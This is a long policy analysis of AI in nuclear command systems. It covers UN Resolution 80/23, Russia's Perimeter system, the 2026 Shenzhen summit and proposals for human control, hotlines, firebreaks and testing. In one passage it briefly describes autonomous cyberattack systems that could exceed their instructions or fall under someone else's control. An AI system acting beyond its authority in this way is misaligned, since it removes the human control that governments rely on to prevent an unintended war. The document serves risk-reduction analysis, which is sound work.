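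AFP does not list AI among the disputed subjects, and the conference had many other reasons to fail. Under the consensus rule, it could not have adopted even an unopposed sentence on human control by itself once states failed to agree on the rest of the document. The next review is due in about five years, so governments that want progress sooner will need to use another forum or pursue the sentence separately from the larger document.

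All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which closed in New York on 4 December 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Twenty-six countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty also attended, along with 46 observers, for a total of 147 countries.

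In their declaration, the TPNW parties warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". Resolution 80/23 does not mention early warning, so lawyers could argue over whether its demand covers those systems. The parties also used "nuclear-armed" in its ordinary sense, so their appeal covered all nine nuclear-armed states. But they also declared that ending reliance on nuclear weapons immediately was "imperative", so no nuclear-armed government could have signed the declaration just to endorse human control.

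Melissa Parke, president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, claimed that the conference had influenced the absent powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had just extended compensation for people harmed by French tests. The timing may support her claim, but both countries had faced domestic pressure on these issues for years. Compensation for past tests is also a much easier concession than a promise about how nuclear forces operate.

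### What a vote without the possessors can do

The resolution is not legally binding, but Assembly resolutions of this kind can contribute over time to customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a long series of Assembly resolutions had not made nuclear weapons illegal in this way, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. By that standard, one resolution that no nuclear-armed state voted for is a very weak basis for a legal rule.

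The resolution's political effect could be larger. Mennesson and Harjani think it creates expectations of responsible conduct and a platform for continued discussion. They treat the opposition of four of the five nuclear-weapon states as a sign that those states take such expectations seriously. This is plausible, but a state could equally have voted no out of habit or because it thought the text was badly written. The Observer Research Foundation is less hopeful and thinks rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve.

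The possessors' own statements are better evidence. The vote led the United States, Britain, France and India to restate their positions before the full membership, and none of the four is known to have retreated since. Mexico did not change their views, but regular public repetition has some value for a promise that outsiders cannot verify, because a government that suddenly refused to repeat it would attract attention.

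Holding a vote also risks committing some governments to continued opposition. Diplomats often repeat their government's vote on the previous year's text, and Russia would find it awkward to abandon its argument that any declaration is premature. If the subject becomes another annual dispute between nuclear and non-nuclear states, a government might avoid the phrase "human control" simply because of who is demanding it. There is little sign of this so far. Pakistan, which abstained in 2025, raised human control at the Security Council on its own initiative a year later.

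Because the item is on the 2026 agenda, sponsors can bring back a revised text, but governments want different changes. Japan, Australia and Switzerland would like more about AI's benefits. Egypt and Zimbabwe want stronger language on disarmament, and Iran asked for its own proposals to appear in future versions. A text that satisfied the first three countries might win over many of the 29 NATO members that abstained, but other governments might be less enthusiastic about it.

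Winning over one nuclear-armed state would be more useful than winning over thirty more states without nuclear weapons, and India looks like the best candidate. Its stated objections are close to Japan's, and it already accepts the principle that humans should take decisions to use nuclear weapons. India has itself said most of what would be in a short resolution stating that principle, with a line on the possible benefits of AI in warning systems. Pakistan might find it hard to oppose such a text for the same reason. The resolution would have to drop the demand for control over whole systems, including the software that shapes a leader's view of an attack.

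The second paragraph of Resolution 80/23 offers a possible compromise. A promise that systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" prohibits something a machine might do, which is easier to describe than adequate human control. Governments would still have to agree whether an alarm that starts a launch conference counts as initiating a decision.

Some non-nuclear states also have influence that does not depend on resolutions, because they help run the warning systems. Canadian officers serve with Americans in NORAD, the joint command that assesses missile warnings for both countries. Australia hosts a ground station for American early-warning satellites, and Denmark hosts an American warning radar in Greenland. These governments can ask Washington privately how software filters the data passing through their territory and whether an officer sees the original signal. In the First Committee,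 Australia voted for the resolution, while Canada and Denmark abstained.

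## Russia, the five-power talks and the Shenzhen summit, 2026

Russia holds about 45 per cent of the warheads in the world's military stockpiles. It seems to be the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that has not publicly promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It also inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation after an attack on the leadership.

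In November 2026 a Russian promise on AI in nuclear command briefly looked possible. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were about to hold the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders, and a Hong Kong newspaper reported that officials preparing for it were discussing the subject. The meeting's declaration does not mention AI.

### Perimeter and its crew

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could destroy the command in Moscow before it could order a response. Their engineers tested Perimeter in November 1984, and it entered service early the next year. Most public knowledge of it comes from a few people who worked on it, especially Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the missile forces, and from David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*.

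On their account, the leadership can switch Perimeter on in a crisis. The system then looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes and shock waves, and tests whether it can still reach the General Staff. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the General Staff, the power to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets fly over the country, they broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

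| Step | Who or what acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the system on | The political or military leadership | Accounts by people who worked on it |
| Detecting explosions and testing communications | Sensors and software | The same accounts |
| Deciding to launch | Duty officers in a bunker | Most accounts, though some describe a machine acting alone |
| Sending the order | Command rockets | The 1984 test, and a Russian commander's public statement in 2011 |
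| Any use of machine learning today | Unknown | None in public |

The third row matters most, but the evidence for it is only fairly good. Some Soviet veterans told American interviewers in the 1990s that Perimeter could fire without human involvement. Hoffman found that the designers had considered a fully automatic version but that the Soviet Union chose the one with a crew. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but he did not say who would make the decision. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. We can only infer whether the improvements left the crew in place.

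If Perimeter still has its crew, it is compatible with the Lima sentence, because people would decide whether to fire. But those officers would have only sensor data to go on, nobody alive to consult, and years of training to carry out this one order. Russia would find the wider 2022 wording much harder to accept, because it requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" a decision, and machines supply nearly all the information.

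Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safety device. A leader who gets an uncertain warning and fears losing the chance to retaliate may feel pressed to fire within minutes. With Perimeter, that leader can switch the system on and wait, because retaliation no longer depends on anyone in Moscow surviving. This is a serious argument, and it applies to the president with seven minutes left and a screen showing 97 per cent. But Perimeter moves the risk of error to a later stage. If an accident with a nuclear weapon happened on Russian soil while military communications were down, the crew could mistake it for the attack they were waiting for.

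### What Moscow has said

Russia's published principles of nuclear deterrence, in both the 2020 and November 2024 versions, already reserve the decision on nuclear use for the president. They don't specify what software may do before or after that decision. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has accepted that human control matters but has insisted that each state choose its own forms of control. Both positions are closer to the Lima sentence than Russia's vote against Resolution 80/23 suggests.

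Russian and Chinese leaders have also issued joint statements on strategic stability, which mostly criticise American missile defences and missile deployments. None appears to promise human control over nuclear weapons. Xi has affirmed that principle with an American president but apparently not with Russia, his closest nuclear-armed partner.

In general remarks at an AI conference, Putin called AI a potentially more powerful tool for creating and for doing harm, including in the military field, according to Kurir's *PUTIN*. He was more worried about dependence on foreigners, and warned that someone abroad could press a button and stop Russia's technology from working, or secretly use a program for their own purposes. A government with that fear will be reluctant to describe the software in its nuclear command system to anyone.

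Several reasons for Russian caution are on record, some better sourced than others. Fakti.bg reported before the summit, without naming a source, that formal limits on nuclear command systems could restrict Russia's freedom of military action. In 2025 Russia's delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that governments lack shared definitions and should treat AI together with other questions of strategic stability. The demand to treat these questions together may be a delaying tactic, but it has some substance. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025. A state that expects the other side's defences to stop part of its retaliation has more use for a system that guarantees the order to retaliate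 will go out.

Ambiguity about who makes the launch decision is also useful to Moscow. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Trump in a public quarrel how dangerous the "Dead Hand", the popular name for Perimeter, could be. Trump said the next day that he was moving two submarines. If Russia said clearly that a crew decides whether to launch, such threats would weaken a little, though retaliation by officers in a bunker is still a fairly strong threat.

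Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian international relations institute IMEMO, also had doubts. He thought it inadvisable for the three presidents to discuss AI in critical weapons systems at all, according to Lenta.ru's *Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили* (2026).

### The five powers after New START

The P5 process is the only standing forum in which Russian nuclear officials meet American, British, French and Chinese ones. China chaired it in 2024–25, Britain in 2025–26, and France took over in 2026. According to Countryman's *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025), deputy ministers last met in December 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine, the five states sent officials two ranks lower, met less often and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Some participants found these talks more substantive than the senior ones. This is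 plausible, since junior officials have less reason to make speeches.

Countryman wanted Britain to hold nine or ten meetings a year and to let no government veto a topic. He proposed AI in nuclear command as one topic, and thought the five should extend the American–Chinese principle to all their members and put it into practice. Britain and France had already accepted the principle, so extending it now means persuading Russia. He also recalled that while the five were negotiating their January 2022 statement on nuclear war, each insisted on additions that diluted the original sentence. They would probably seek additions to a sentence on human control too, with Russia perhaps raising missile defence and China no first use.

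The forum gained importance when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, by its own counting rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, and Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea", the Arms Control Association noted. Russia repeated the offer in the week of the expiry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but Trump turned it down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

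An American official then called five-power talks the "next logical, natural step", though only one of several possible formats, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. A Chinese official replied that it was neither fair nor realistic to expect China to join three-way talks while its arsenal was so much smaller. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, wanted an agreement that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and addressed the growth of China's stockpile, but did not explain where it would be negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

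The five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. They did not publicise the talks, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) relies on several diplomats who spoke anonymously. None of the five governments had described the content or results when the article was published, so it is unclear whether AI came up. In April, the French foreign minister listed topics France wanted the five to discuss that year, including a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons, the test ban treaty and measures to reduce strategic risks. The list did not mention AI by name, but measures to reduce strategic risks could include it.

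The mood that week was poor. At a public event in New York on 8 October, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, repeated the charge that China had carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. Several diplomatic observers found his presentation "confrontational". The American mission's announcement of the event had called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". By this reasoning, a promise of human control over launch decisions would be worth even less, because seismic stations can detect most nuclear tests but nobody outside a government can observe who takes its launch decisions. Yet the same administration had restated that promise at the United Nations a year earlier. Like most governments, Washington seems to judge unverifiable promises by who is making them.

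### A report eight days before the summit

The idea of a three-way meeting dates back to at least 1 September, when the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said the governments were considering one, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Kremlin signals possible three-way meeting at APEC summit between Putin, Trump, Xi*. Trump wanted to discuss what he calls denuclearisation. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that he had raised it with Xi in May and claimed a very positive response, but that by his own account China had made no commitment.

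On 11 November the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials of the three countries had spent weeks trying to agree on an agenda. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Україну відсунуть на другий план?*, which relays the newspaper's account, the negotiators had largely set aside North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine and were looking for subjects they could agree on, chiefly the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. The Americans were pressing for controls on all three arsenals, and China had offered to talk about nuclear transparency instead. One source thought agreeing on AI would be fairly easy because none of the three would have to change its policy much.

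Other outlets made this sound more certain than it was. The newspaper's sources described a draft agenda and a commitment the talks might produce, and no government confirmed that a text on AI existed. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said only that a broad range of issues could be discussed. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that he also said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda.

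The two sides disagreed even on the format of the meeting. The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 November that Beijing wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while the Americans wanted an open conversation.

On 17 November Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, suggested in TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures* that the three countries might agree on a binding declaration on human control over nuclear use, followed by technical talks on good practice. TASS is Russia's state news agency, but its publication of the proposal is not evidence that the Russian government liked it.

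### The declaration of 19 November

The three presidents met for a little over an hour. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) prints their "Declaration toward Peace", which has four numbered points. In the first, they commit their countries to reforming the United Nations. In the second, they plan to produce more refined petroleum. In the third, they uphold the immunity of state officials and warn the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, not to abuse its jurisdiction. The fourth point, on nuclear weapons, is two sentences long. The first sentence repeats the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence on nuclear war, and the second promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

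The declaration contains nothing on AI, human control, or nuclear command. The White House and the Russian foreign ministry published versions that differ mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the declaration contains no such pledge.

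The nuclear point covers less than the statement the same three countries signed with Britain and France in January 2022, and the Shenzhen text leaves out two parts of that statement. The 2022 statement included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, as Kimball pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). It also included each country's intention to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use, which is the closest Russia has come to promising anything about how it controls its own weapons.

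Putin told reporters that the leaders had touched on the threats that AI's development might bring at their meeting, according to Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission*. He did not connect these threats with nuclear weapons. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The next day, the American treasury secretary described a US–Chinese understanding on military decisions. Neither Trump nor the treasury secretary said that Putin had made any such commitment.

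| Subject | Reported before the summit | In the declaration | Said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | A main subject of preparatory talks | Nothing | Putin: threats from AI discussed in general |
| Joint statement against nuclear war | Under discussion | The sentence of 1985 | Kimball: useful but insufficient |
| Limits on the three arsenals | Sought by Washington, resisted by Beijing | Nothing | Trump: very hard to do |
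| Further talks | China offered talks on transparency | A dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date | Wang Yi: coordination at working level |

Putin said that the meeting had not set ambitious goals, that nobody would have to carry out its decisions, and that the three leaders had not agreed to meet regularly. He thought they had reached a mutual understanding on some questions, if not an agreement, according to Sputnik's *International Security Largely Depends on Russia, China, US* (2026). In his Newsweek article *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), Shane Croucher compared the declaration to an index card that belongs in the trash.

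### Why AI dropped out

The South China Morning Post's sources probably knew something about the talks on AI, because other parts of the report proved correct. It mentioned a joint statement against nuclear war, which later appeared, and the declaration avoided Ukraine and Korea, as the report had suggested. The sources may still have exaggerated, since officials who want a topic on an agenda sometimes tell a newspaper that it is already there.

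Russia may have objected to including AI. A refusal would fit its argument that nobody has defined human control, its interest in keeping other states uncertain about Perimeter, and its wish to negotiate on AI and missile defence together. This evidence is circumstantial, and none of the reports identifies Russia as the government that kept AI out. Putin also raised AI himself afterwards, which he had no need to do if he had just blocked it.

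Washington and Beijing had their own reasons to keep AI out of a three-way text. They had set up a bilateral dialogue on AI in September and were about to announce their own understanding. They might also have preferred not to give an equal say to Russia, which is much weaker in AI. Trump also had less to gain from a sentence that Joe Biden had already obtained from Xi than from denuclearisation.

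The simplest explanation is that the leaders reused the sentence on nuclear war because all three countries had endorsed it in 2022 and nobody needed to negotiate it. Russia had never signed the Lima sentence, and its lawyers would have wanted time to review it. The governments had little time, since they were still arguing over the format nine days before the meeting. If this is right, haste explains the omission better than Russian hostility does, and the governments could still take up the subject in the new dialogue.

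The dialogue may not take place. The declaration gives no date, level or agenda for it. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that American and Chinese officials last held a formal arms control meeting in November 2023, and that the United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. In a small change, Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins in arms control. The omission may not mean much, because Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese were asking him to give up 2,000 weapons.

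### Three, five or nine

The larger formats cover more pairs of states, but they add less to the principle than one might expect.

| Format | Share of warheads in military stockpiles | Pairs of states, out of 36 | Members that do not appear to have accepted human control | Regular forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 89% | 3 | Russia | Promised in Shenzhen |
| Five | 95% | 10 | Russia | P5 process |
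| Nine | 100% | 36 | Russia, Israel, North Korea | None |

Russia is the missing government in both of the smaller formats. Britain and France would bring no new commitment to a five-power text, since they have promised more than the Lima sentence since 2022. Their presence might still change what China and Russia are willing to do. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that British and French participation could help bring China into risk-reduction measures. Russia has also pressed for the two to take part in any multilateral arms control.

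The argument is more convincing for limits on weapons than for AI. China's main complaint about three-way talks is that it would be negotiating with two states that have much larger arsenals. If Britain and France joined, China would no longer have the smallest. Kimball counts about 550 long-range launchers in China, fewer than 800 each in Russia and the United States, and about 96 in Britain and France together. These comparisons matter when governments negotiate a freeze, but they hardly matter for a promise that people will decide on nuclear use, because a state with 200 warheads would make the same commitment as one with 4,000. China has already made that promise without Britain or France present.

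Britain and France also have doubts. They have long avoided arms control talks outside the P5 process because their arsenals are small, and Europeans fear that the United States might make concessions on Ukraine in exchange for Russian cooperation. Both countries belong to the International Criminal Court, so they could not sign the Shenzhen declaration as it stands without disowning part of their own foreign policy. The Western paper of 2022 had created the same problem for Russia by placing a sentence on human control next to a condemnation of Russia.

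American allies without nuclear weapons worry about being left out of decisions that affect them. According to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump's trip raised fresh questions among them about his closeness to Xi and Putin. It quotes Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." According to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), published before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Japan and South Korea were expected to watch for any sign that he would accommodate Chinese claims in the Pacific. It also warned that concessions could encourage the spread of nuclear weapons in the region.

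A sentence on human control would take nothing away from these countries. Japan and South Korea would be safer if Chinese, Russian and American launches required a human decision. These allies worry about what the United States might concede at a summit to get such a sentence, and how they would find out. The United States could ease much of that worry with little effort by showing allies the text beforehand and keeping it separate from any bargain on Ukraine or Taiwan.

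The nine nuclear-armed states have no forum, and convening one would raise the question of nuclear status, which differs for India, Israel and North Korea. If the aim is to win over Russia, an agreement between Russia and China may be a better start than any of the larger formats. The two countries agreed in 1994 not to aim nuclear missiles at each other, and in 2009 to notify each other of missile launches. A Russian–Chinese version of the Lima sentence would need no American involvement or NATO wording, and Putin could present it as a product of the partnership with China. The five could then adopt a sentence that each had already accepted elsewhere, which is roughly how detargeting became a joint pledge in 2000.

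### Giving notice of launches

The new dialogue will also need something practical to discuss, and the most developed proposal is advance notice of missile launches. ECFR suggests an agreement among the United States, Russia and China. The United States and Russia already notify each other, as do Russia and China, so the missing agreement is between the United States and China. China has rejected calls for new agreements of this kind. But it gave the United States and other countries notice of its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, which suggests that it objects mainly to being required to give notice.

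ECFR also proposes that China set up an equivalent of the American and Russian risk reduction centres. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure Moscow that the change in their forces' alert level was not aimed at Russia. Britain and France, which already announce launches under the Hague Code of Conduct, could join a wider agreement with little extra effort, and could open centres too.

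Advance notice of a launch has to reach the radar crews who will detect it. In January 1995 Russian crews detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and the alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

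Launch notification would help whether or not a state uses AI for early warning. A notice comes from the other government, so it gives officers a reason to doubt a false alarm even if all their own sensors and software indicate an attack. An attacker could send a false notice, but a notice specifies a launch area, time and impact zone, and a large attack would not match them. Russia already accepts this kind of obligation to both the United States and China.

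## Proposals for making human control specific and checkable

Satellites cannot show whether an officer checked a warning before it reached the president, and the existing texts on human control don't make clear whether a state that skipped this check would be violating them. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* argued that agreements now have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. American and Chinese specialists have proposed several safeguards, most of which are easier to write down than to check.

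### One system under six wordings

Suppose a nuclear-armed state installs a program that merges satellite and radar data into a single probability of attack. The program also ranks five responses, ranging from waiting to a large nuclear strike, and shows the probability and the ranked list on the leader's screen. No officer sees the separate sensor readings first, and nobody edits the list. The leader decides, and crews carry out the order.

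| Text | Words that matter | The unchecked warning | The ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Restricts it | Probably restricts it |
| Seoul, September 2024 | The same words, but only as something "especially crucial" | Discourages it | Probably discourages it |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Allows it | Allows it |
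| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight over "command, control and communications systems" | Unclear, because the text does not name early warning | Restricts it if the program counts as part of the command system |
| American report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Restricts it | Restricts it |
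| Shenzhen, November 2026, as Scott Bessent described it | Humans "always be involved" in military decisions | Allows it | Allows it |

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the American report, in which the Trump administration repeated most of the 2022 promise but left out the word "critical". Read literally, the promise now covers everything that informs the president's decision, however minor. An official may have dropped the word only to shorten the sentence, and the promise commits only the United States, but it is still stronger than the one Bessent described on television six months later.

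A small change would make the system acceptable under all six texts. The state could show the raw satellite and radar data to a warning officer who has the authority to hold back the alarm, and let a staff officer add options to the list or remove them. This might take a minute or two, which is a lot if the leader has seven. The change would help only if the officers were willing to use their authority.

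Another change would have the program send the launch order itself if the leader has not answered within five minutes. The 2022 and 2026 promises rule this out because no human would be executing the decision, and Resolution 80/23 asks states to promise that their systems will not "autonomously initiate" such decisions. The Lima sentence probably rules it out too, though a government could claim that the leader made the decision earlier, when approving the time limit. Bessent's formula is the weakest here because a leader who had five minutes to say no was arguably "involved", although Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

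### A shared definition

In September 2026, the Brookings Institution's *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of what the two governments could do, written by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

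Sisson and Jiang both belong to an unofficial dialogue, run by Brookings and Tsinghua University since 2019, whose members have already done some of the groundwork. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American and Chinese teams each wrote their own definitions so that each side could tell exactly what the other meant. Two separate lists are much less than an agreed definition, but negotiators can use them to see where the meanings differ before agreeing on a summit text that hides the difference.

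Russia would probably object to Jiang's phrase. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define the term, and it made the same complaint about "predictability" and "explainability". A definition written jointly by the United States and China would partly answer this objection, but Russia might not like a definition it had no part in writing.

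Governments could avoid the phrase "human control" by listing specific uses of AI. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, supports Sisson's earlier proposal to build a hierarchy of risks, and also wants the United States and China to recognise each other's red lines. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and says both sides should weigh the possible benefits. Governments should find it easy to put scheduling missile maintenance at one end of the list and launching missiles at the other, since hardly anyone objects to the first use or defends the second. They would argue about the uses in between, such as merging warnings and ranking options.

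Two American experts disagree about using AI to prepare ranked options for nuclear strikes. In a speech that the Arms Control Association published in July 2026, Daryl Kimball proposed that no state should use AI to choose targets for its nuclear war plans or to adapt those targets during a conflict. Christopher Ford, a former official, sees a possible benefit for a president warned of a nuclear attack, who may have only a few minutes to respond. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, he argues that software could allow a more careful choice by estimating the military effect and civilian harm of options tailored to the crisis. He accepts that many human advisers with hours or days to work would probably do better.

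Ford's comparison is right for the worst case, a missile attack that leaves only minutes to decide, but weaker for a slower crisis, in which the software might replace people who would have objected. Tests of language models in simulated crises also give little reason to trust a machine's ranking of options, though a purpose-built tool might do better. A compromise would let software estimate the consequences of options that officers had prepared in advance, but not invent or rank new ones. This would give Kimball most of what he wants while ruling out the tailored options that Ford wants.

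### Attacks on command systems

Sisson's main proposed red line is that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, she argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang would forbid autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

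Neither proposal bans attacks on command systems, so a general could still order one. Pakistan's ambassador went further in November, telling the Security Council that nobody should ever use AI to target these systems. The narrower American and Chinese versions are probably more realistic, because armed forces that plan to blind an enemy in a conventional war will not readily give up that option, even where the same equipment also serves nuclear forces. Jiang (2026) had already addressed this overlap in a policy brief that May, adding AI to space and cyberspace as a source of entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces.

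A rule about who starts an attack is hard to check because the victim can see an intruder in its network but not the person or program that sent it. The victim may not even know whether the intrusion was meant for spying or destruction. The rule would still take away an excuse. A government can now explain an attack by saying that its software acted by itself, but under Sisson's rule it would then be admitting that it had broken its promise.

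The most useful message a government can send over a hotline in a crisis is an admission that an accident has happened. A government that expects severe consequences for admitting one will delay, perhaps for longer than its rival is prepared to wait. An agreement would therefore work better if it treated a prompt, honest report as compliance and reserved the harsher response for states that concealed an accident.

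### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang proposes a dedicated hotline between the American and Chinese armed forces because he worries that their automated systems could react to each other. One country's defensive software might block suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened. A call could establish that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that officials were still investigating. Later in September the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, but they did not publish any obligation to use it.

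China's record with hotlines is discouraging. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States. She thinks they refused because of how the Chinese system works, since junior officers have no power to act and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which could take days. Automated systems could do a lot of damage in that time.

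Standard written messages might work better than a telephone. The governments could agree in advance on a few, such as "we did not order this and are investigating", and authorise duty officers to send them without further approval. Leaders would make the political decision when they approved the wording. The American and Russian risk reduction centres already exchange written notices in set formats, so the idea needs no new technology. But Beijing would have to trust duty officers to send messages about nuclear risk, and Freeman's account suggests it would hesitate.

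An attacker could also send the same message falsely to gain an hour. The recipient would have to check it against events, as with a launch notice, and a claim of accident would stop being believable once the problem spread to a second command network.

### Keeping the launch system apart

Kimball's most concrete proposal is to keep early-warning software physically disconnected from the network that carries launch orders. The software would send its results to a display, and a person would have to read them and then speak or type any launch order. He also wants "firebreaks", automatic blocks that stop any step towards nuclear use until a human approves it. In a September editorial for the Arms Control Association, he suggested that the nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on how to build these firebreaks.

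According to Kimball, the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems rather than separate them. He warns that someone could then cause an accidental nuclear launch by misconfiguring software meant mainly for conventional forces. Integration appeals to commanders who want a single picture of the war, so the United States would give up a real advantage by promising to keep the systems separate.

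Nuclear planners want a weapon always to fire when the leader orders it and never to fire otherwise. A firebreak reduces the risk of an unordered launch but makes an ordered one less certain. If a fault or a hacker locked the firebreak in place, the state could not retaliate, which would frighten a government with a small arsenal most. Such a government will probably prefer a simple device that needs two people and two keys to one that needs software.

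Separation would also not help with the hypothetical system described earlier, because the leader would still read "97 per cent" on one network and give the order on the other. Separation removes the risk of a launch without a human, which is the risk the Lima sentence covers, but not the risk that a human orders a launch because of bad information.

### Testing standards and reports

Governments are unlikely to show each other their warning software, but they might compare how they test it. Perry World House, whose new project is looking for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept, sees an opportunity in AI's commercial origins. Companies and standards bodies have already published many of their tests, so an agreement could refer to those without mentioning a classified programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration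 into Nuclear Weapons Command* addresses how a government should assess the risks before it installs AI.

An exchange could include specific commitments on testing. A state might promise to test every decision-support program with sensor failures, planted false alarms and repeated identical questions, and to shuffle the order of the options to see whether the advice changes. Jensen and colleagues repeated questions and shuffled options with commercial models and found a lot of inconsistency. The state would not have to publish its results, so its rivals would learn only that it knew what to look for. That would still have some value to them, because a false alarm in Beijing also endangers Washington.

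The approach suits language models better than early-warning systems. Nobody sells a commercial program for recognising intercontinental missiles, and an attacker could learn from a public test for one what a convincing fake looks like. An enemy could also learn from a list of tests which faults the state does not test for.

In his July speech, Kimball asked nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their command systems, and the safeguards around them, to a standing group of government experts. His September editorial also called for independent audits. A national auditor with a security clearance could examine these systems, and the US Congress ordered a review of roughly this kind in its 2022 defence act, but foreign governments would have to take the auditor's word. An international auditor would be more credible, but no nuclear-armed state is likely to let one in.

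### Declarations side by side

The easiest proposal to carry out is for each state to publish its own policy. Resolution 80/23 asks the nuclear-weapon states to do this, and some that opposed the resolution have partly complied. France's report to the 2026 NPT conference referred to the 2022 promise, and the American report restated it.

Russia's report went further than any other known Russian statement on human control. It stated that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the highest leadership, and called this approach an "immutable constant". The Arms Control Association therefore counts all five nuclear-weapon states, along with India and Pakistan, as having affirmed human control in some form, which weakens the view that Russia is the only holdout among the five. The Russian statement describes a practice and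 does not mention the launch decision, so it is vaguer than the Lima text. It would also be compatible with Perimeter if officers in the bunker still decide. However, the wording is Russia's own, and Russian officials were willing to publish it.

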